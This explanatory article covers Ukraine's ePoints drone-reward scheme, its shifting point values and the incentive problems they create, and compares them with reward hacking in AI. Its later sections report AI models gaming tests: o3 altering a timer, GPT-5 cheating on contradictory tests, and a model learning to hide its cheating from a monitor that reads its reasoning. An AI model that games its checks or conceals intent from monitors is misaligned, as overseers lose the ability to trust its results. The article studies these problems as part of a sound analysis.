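Since August 2024, Ukraine has given its drone units points for video-confirmed hits on Russian targets, and the units exchange the points for equipment. Dönitz's captains could win a medal with their tonnage claims, whereas a Ukrainian unit's score helps decide how many drones it can fly the next month. A unit that scores badly may therefore have less to fight with.

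### How a unit earns and spends points

The scheme's official name is Army of Drones: Bonus, but most people call it ePoints. Crews upload their footage to DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield data, and analysts in Kyiv check it. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the analysts classify each claim as a hit or a destroyed target. In mid-2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

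The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The attack drone's video cuts out when the drone explodes, so a second drone usually has to film the result. That film serves as evidence, as wreckage did for the guns of 1940, and it also works where nobody can reach the wreck.

Units use their points to choose equipment from Brave1 Market, the government defence technology agency's online catalogue, and the state pays the manufacturer. Soldiers receive no personal prize money. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the 1.7 million points that the National Guard had collected by November at $195 million, or about $115 a point. If killing an infantryman still earns 12 points, as it did in 2025, each kill brings the unit about $1,400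 of equipment.

### Changing the prices

The government sets the point values and has changed them several times to redirect effort. The published values, which come from different sources and dates, show how far they moved:

| Target | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 2 or 3 | 12 |
| Drone pilot | 3.2 | 25 |
| Tank | 40 | 8 |

Sources differ on when the infantry value reached 12. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) already gave that figure in June 2025, but Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* dates a doubling of the reward to September. The later values for tanks and pilots come from a unit commander whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed in August 2025. The values are now classified, so outsiders can't check the current ones.

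A crew deciding where to send a drone has to consider the chance of a confirmed success as well as the points it would earn. Suppose a drone has one chance in ten of destroying a tank and one in four of killing an infantryman. If a tank earns 40 points and an infantryman 2, attacking a tank earns an average of 4 points per drone and attacking an infantryman 0.5. If the points change to 8 and 12, the averages become 0.8 and 3, so the infantryman becomes the better target for the crew without any order from headquarters.

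Some of these changes came in response to complaints. Shevko reports that drone teams sometimes chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close, and that commanders raised the points for infantry after heated meetings with the commander-in-chief. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot, then objected that an enemy infantryman was worth 12 points but a skilled drone operator, who was far more dangerous, only 3.2. By 2026 an enemy drone pilot was worth twice as many points as an infantryman.

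Besides drone strikes, the scheme now rewards reconnaissance, deliveries by ground robots and the rescue of wounded soldiers. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine added snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Костенко (2026) reported the latest change on 4 December in *За збиття реактивних "Шахедів" військовим нараховуватимуть єБали*. Small air-defence units earn five times as much for hitting a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 attack drone as for an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed. The ministry wants them to make better use of new weapons such as fast interceptor drones and automatic turrets.

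### More hits, but about the same number of casualties

The number of verified hits rose steeply in 2026. LB.ua's *Від початку року Сили оборони дронами уразили понад мільйон ворожих цілей* (2026) gives monthly totals for the first half of the year, and Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, gives October's. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) counts the Russian soldiers whom drones killed or wounded:

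| Month in 2026 | Verified hits | Soldiers killed or wounded | Casualties per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 28 |
| March | 157,200 | 33,989 | 22 |
| June | 200,218 | 27,072 | 14 |
| October | 257,264 | about 34,500 | 13 |

The October casualty figure is extrapolated to the whole month from the ministry's count for the first 25 days. Hits rose to almost two and a half times their January level by October, but casualties rose by only about a sixth. If each casualty took one hit, hits on everything else nearly tripled, from about 76,000 to 223,000.

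This could be good news, if crews were destroying more supply trucks, air-defence systems and drones. They could also have been hitting more targets of little value, or hitting the same ones repeatedly. A hit counts even if it destroys nothing. The ministry's breakdown for 2025, in Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026), doesn't show which is true. It lists about 240,000 hits on personnel, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on drones, but more than half of the year's 819,737 hits were in other categories. Monthly totals for each kind of target, with the share destroyed, would show what the extra hits achieved.

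The government also credits higher rewards with more Russian casualties. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, that raising the reward for hitting soldiers had "delivered results". Drone units reported over 18,000 Russians eliminated in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and close to 30,000 a month by January. But the reward rose in September, so the increase can't explain much of the doubling before then. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the Russians had pulled their equipment back and were relying more on small groups of infantry. Crews would then have hit more soldiers even at the old reward. Winter also left soldiers with less cover.

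The ministry could measure the effect of a new point value by introducing it in randomly chosen units a month before the others. Comparing the two groups would remove most of the influence of the season and of Russian tactics.

Even an accurate casualty count is only an indirect measure of progress toward winning the war. In January 2026 President Zelensky set the "optimal level" of Russian losses at about 50,000 a month, enough to exceed Russia's reinforcements. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst at the Black Bird Group in Finland, pointed out that the casualty reports don't separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to the front. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment thought that Russia could no longer build reserves at this rate of loss, but that killing infantry alone would not win the war.

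### Complaints from the front

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and heard mixed opinions. A soldier of the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said the scheme helped motivate exhausted men, and one from the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade valued it for replacing lost equipment. A soldier called Dymytro complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles others had already disabled.

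His complaint is an anecdote, and nobody has published how often this happens, but the point values make it plausible. If analysts award points for each hit separately, a tank that one unit damages and another destroys is worth 60 points in total, while a tank destroyed at the first attempt is worth 40. DELTA stores the footage, so the analysts could check a random sample of vehicle hits for earlier damage and publish the result.

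Shevko also collected accusations that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commanded a drone regiment, blamed this on selfish commanders, who he said were a minority. Another commander, quoted in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, said that competition for points stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Both men lead units in the scheme, so their assurances are no stronger evidence than the complaints.

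Other objections follow from the rules, however many commanders are selfish. A unit in a sector with few Russians has few chances to score. The defence analyst Mölling points out in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* that such a unit still has to replace lost drones, and that a low score doesn't prove it is doing its job badly. A quiet sector could also come under attack next month. High scores may be due to experienced pilots or easy conditions, and the government has not published how far it allows for these.

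The scheme can also widen the gap between well-supplied and poorly supplied units, because a unit needs drones to score the points that earn it more. Shevko reports that many units got only about 20 per cent of their drones from the scheme in 2025. If such a unit had scored nothing, it would have had 80 drones instead of 100, a serious loss, but it could still have flown missions. The effect would be larger for units that depend more on points.

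Slow delivery was a common complaint in 2025, when one captain said her company had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. Mukhina (2026) reports in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* that items in stock now arrive in about eight days. Paying manufacturers has become the bigger problem. Under a law that took effect in June 2026, a parliamentary committee must approve how the ministry uses the tax revenue that funds the scheme. According to Censor.NET's *State owes manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias for "E-points"*, some manufacturers had delivered equipment without being paid and were struggling to pay wages. The ministry told UNN, in *Payments under the ePoints program are delayed*, that it had funding until the end of 2026, would pay what it owed, and planned to change the points.

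By November the ministry had counted more than 774,000 delivered items. That is a measure of effort, like tons of bombs dropped. Meanwhile, Yurii Butusov, who commands a drone company, described a critical shortage of drones at the front.

### How training can reward the wrong thing

The verified footage also supplies most of the roughly five million labelled images in Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training software to recognise targets. Because crews film what earns points, valuable targets that earn few points may be scarce in the collection. The software itself learns from labels, not points, though other systems do learn from a score.

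In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and a scoring rule turns each result into a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the program to make actions with high rewards more likely. If a mistake in the rule gives a high reward to a useless action, training makes that action more likely too, which researchers call reward hacking.

A system trained on the points for tanks could learn to damage them repeatedly instead of destroying them. Suppose a simulated drone receives 20 points for every hit that damages a tank and 40 for destroying it. Damaging the tank three times and leaving it earns 60 points, 20 more than destroying it at once, so training would favour leaving it. A Ukrainian commander might see that this served no purpose and forbid it, but the training procedure uses only the points.

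An early documented case comes from a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Robert Feldt used an evolutionary method to develop software to control the brakes on the cable that stops the aircraft. The method copies the best-scoring programs with random changes and tests them again. Programs scored better when they put less force on the aircraft, cable and pilot. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) reports that programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading, so the simulation scored fatal landings as perfectly gentle.

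In a better-known military story from 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that killed its operator because he was preventing it from scoring points. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment, so the story is not evidence.

### How often it happens now

Recent measurements come mostly from general AI models writing software, which is often checked for correctness by a test program. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks and under 1 per cent at another. METR suspected that the rates differed so much because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 sometimes altered the timer instead.

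*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, made cheating easier to identify by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time in one version. This doesn't measure how often it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made honest work harder, since programmers use test results to find their mistakes. Stricter instructions helped much more on some tasks than on others.

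Cheating can also change what an evaluation appears to show. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider either figure robust. The tests were not military, so they don't show how a weapon or a targeting system would behave.

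The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than two and a half hemibels. A much smaller difference in the results can produce such a gap, because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks honestly, while on 16-hour tasks it completes 45 per cent honestly and cheats on another 30 per cent. If cheating counts as failure, the curve falls to 50 per cent at about 13 hours. If it counts as success, the rate at 16 hours is 75 per cent, and the curve doesn't fall to 50 per cent until 256 hours, much longer than any task in the example.

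### What the remedies cost

Independent confirmation is the most direct defence against false claims. In October 2026 Ukrainian analysts had to verify about 8,300 hits a day. At three minutes each, that takes 415 hours of work a day, or about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Confirmation also ties up front-line units' drones, which can't be used for anything else while they film a result.

Requiring confirmation also lowers the reward for work that is hard to film. A pilot in the 411th drone regiment told Shevko that his crews' missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind the front didn't count, because nobody could confirm them. If a crew can prove only one in four of its successes there, those targets need four times the points to be equally attractive. The ministry has since planned higher rewards for longer range. Sinead Baker of Business Insider wrote, in a report that Low (2026) reposted,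 that the scheme was drawing units towards targets more than 100 kilometres from the front.

Video can't help when a claim is true but worthless, such as a real hit on a tank that was already disabled. A trained system can also learn to deceive its checker. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitoring model caught about 95 per cent of another model's systematic cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. When they also penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the monitored model learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A checker is therefore more trustworthy if its verdict isn't used in training, although the cheating it finds then has to be corrected in some other way.

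Using several measures helps if a unit can't raise them all with the same trick. Ukraine's points for reconnaissance and rescue give units a reason to do work other than killing. But each new task needs its own rules of proof and its own points value, and adding up all the points produces a single score again. A unit can then neglect a task worth few points and make up the difference elsewhere. Minimum standards avoid this, for example by requiring every unit to keep its sector under observation before it can spend any points, but someone has to set the standards and check that units meet them.

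Changing the point values is quick and needs little extra staff, but it makes old and new scores impossible to compare. A force that destroys 100 tanks and kills 1,000 infantrymen earns 6,000 points at 40 per tank and 2 per infantryman, but 12,800 for the same results at 8 and 12. Officials therefore have to keep the original counts as well as the points. They can also correct only the distortions they have noticed, and by then units may have spent months responding to the old values. The same is true of repairing a reward rule in a simulation. Feldt could correct the overflow once he had found it, but he might not have looked for it if the program had seemed to work well.

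The last remedy is to judge results by a measure that plays no part in the reward. For a trained system, this means a separate test that neither the training procedure nor the model can access. Such tests cannot guide training, and they are expensive because developers must replace any that leak. Repeated use makes them less reliable even if they stay secret. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would succeed in half of all possible tasks, and tests each on 100 hidden tasks. By chance, the best version will score about 59 per cent. If the developer keeps that version and reports its score, the score will overstate its ability, and the developer would need a fresh test to discover this.

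In June 2026 the Ukrainian ministry announced a partial version, a trial of guaranteed monthly drone deliveries. The amounts are to depend on each unit's tasks and the intensity of its fighting, with a reserve for extra needs. This would protect units that hold quiet sectors or do work that earns no points. It also brings back the headquarters planning that the points partly replaced, and gives units a reason to exaggerate how heavy their fighting is. The ministry could judge the trial by a measure that earns no points, such as how often Russian assault groups reach Ukrainian positions. If it later used that figure to promote commanders, they would have a reason to report fewer assaults.
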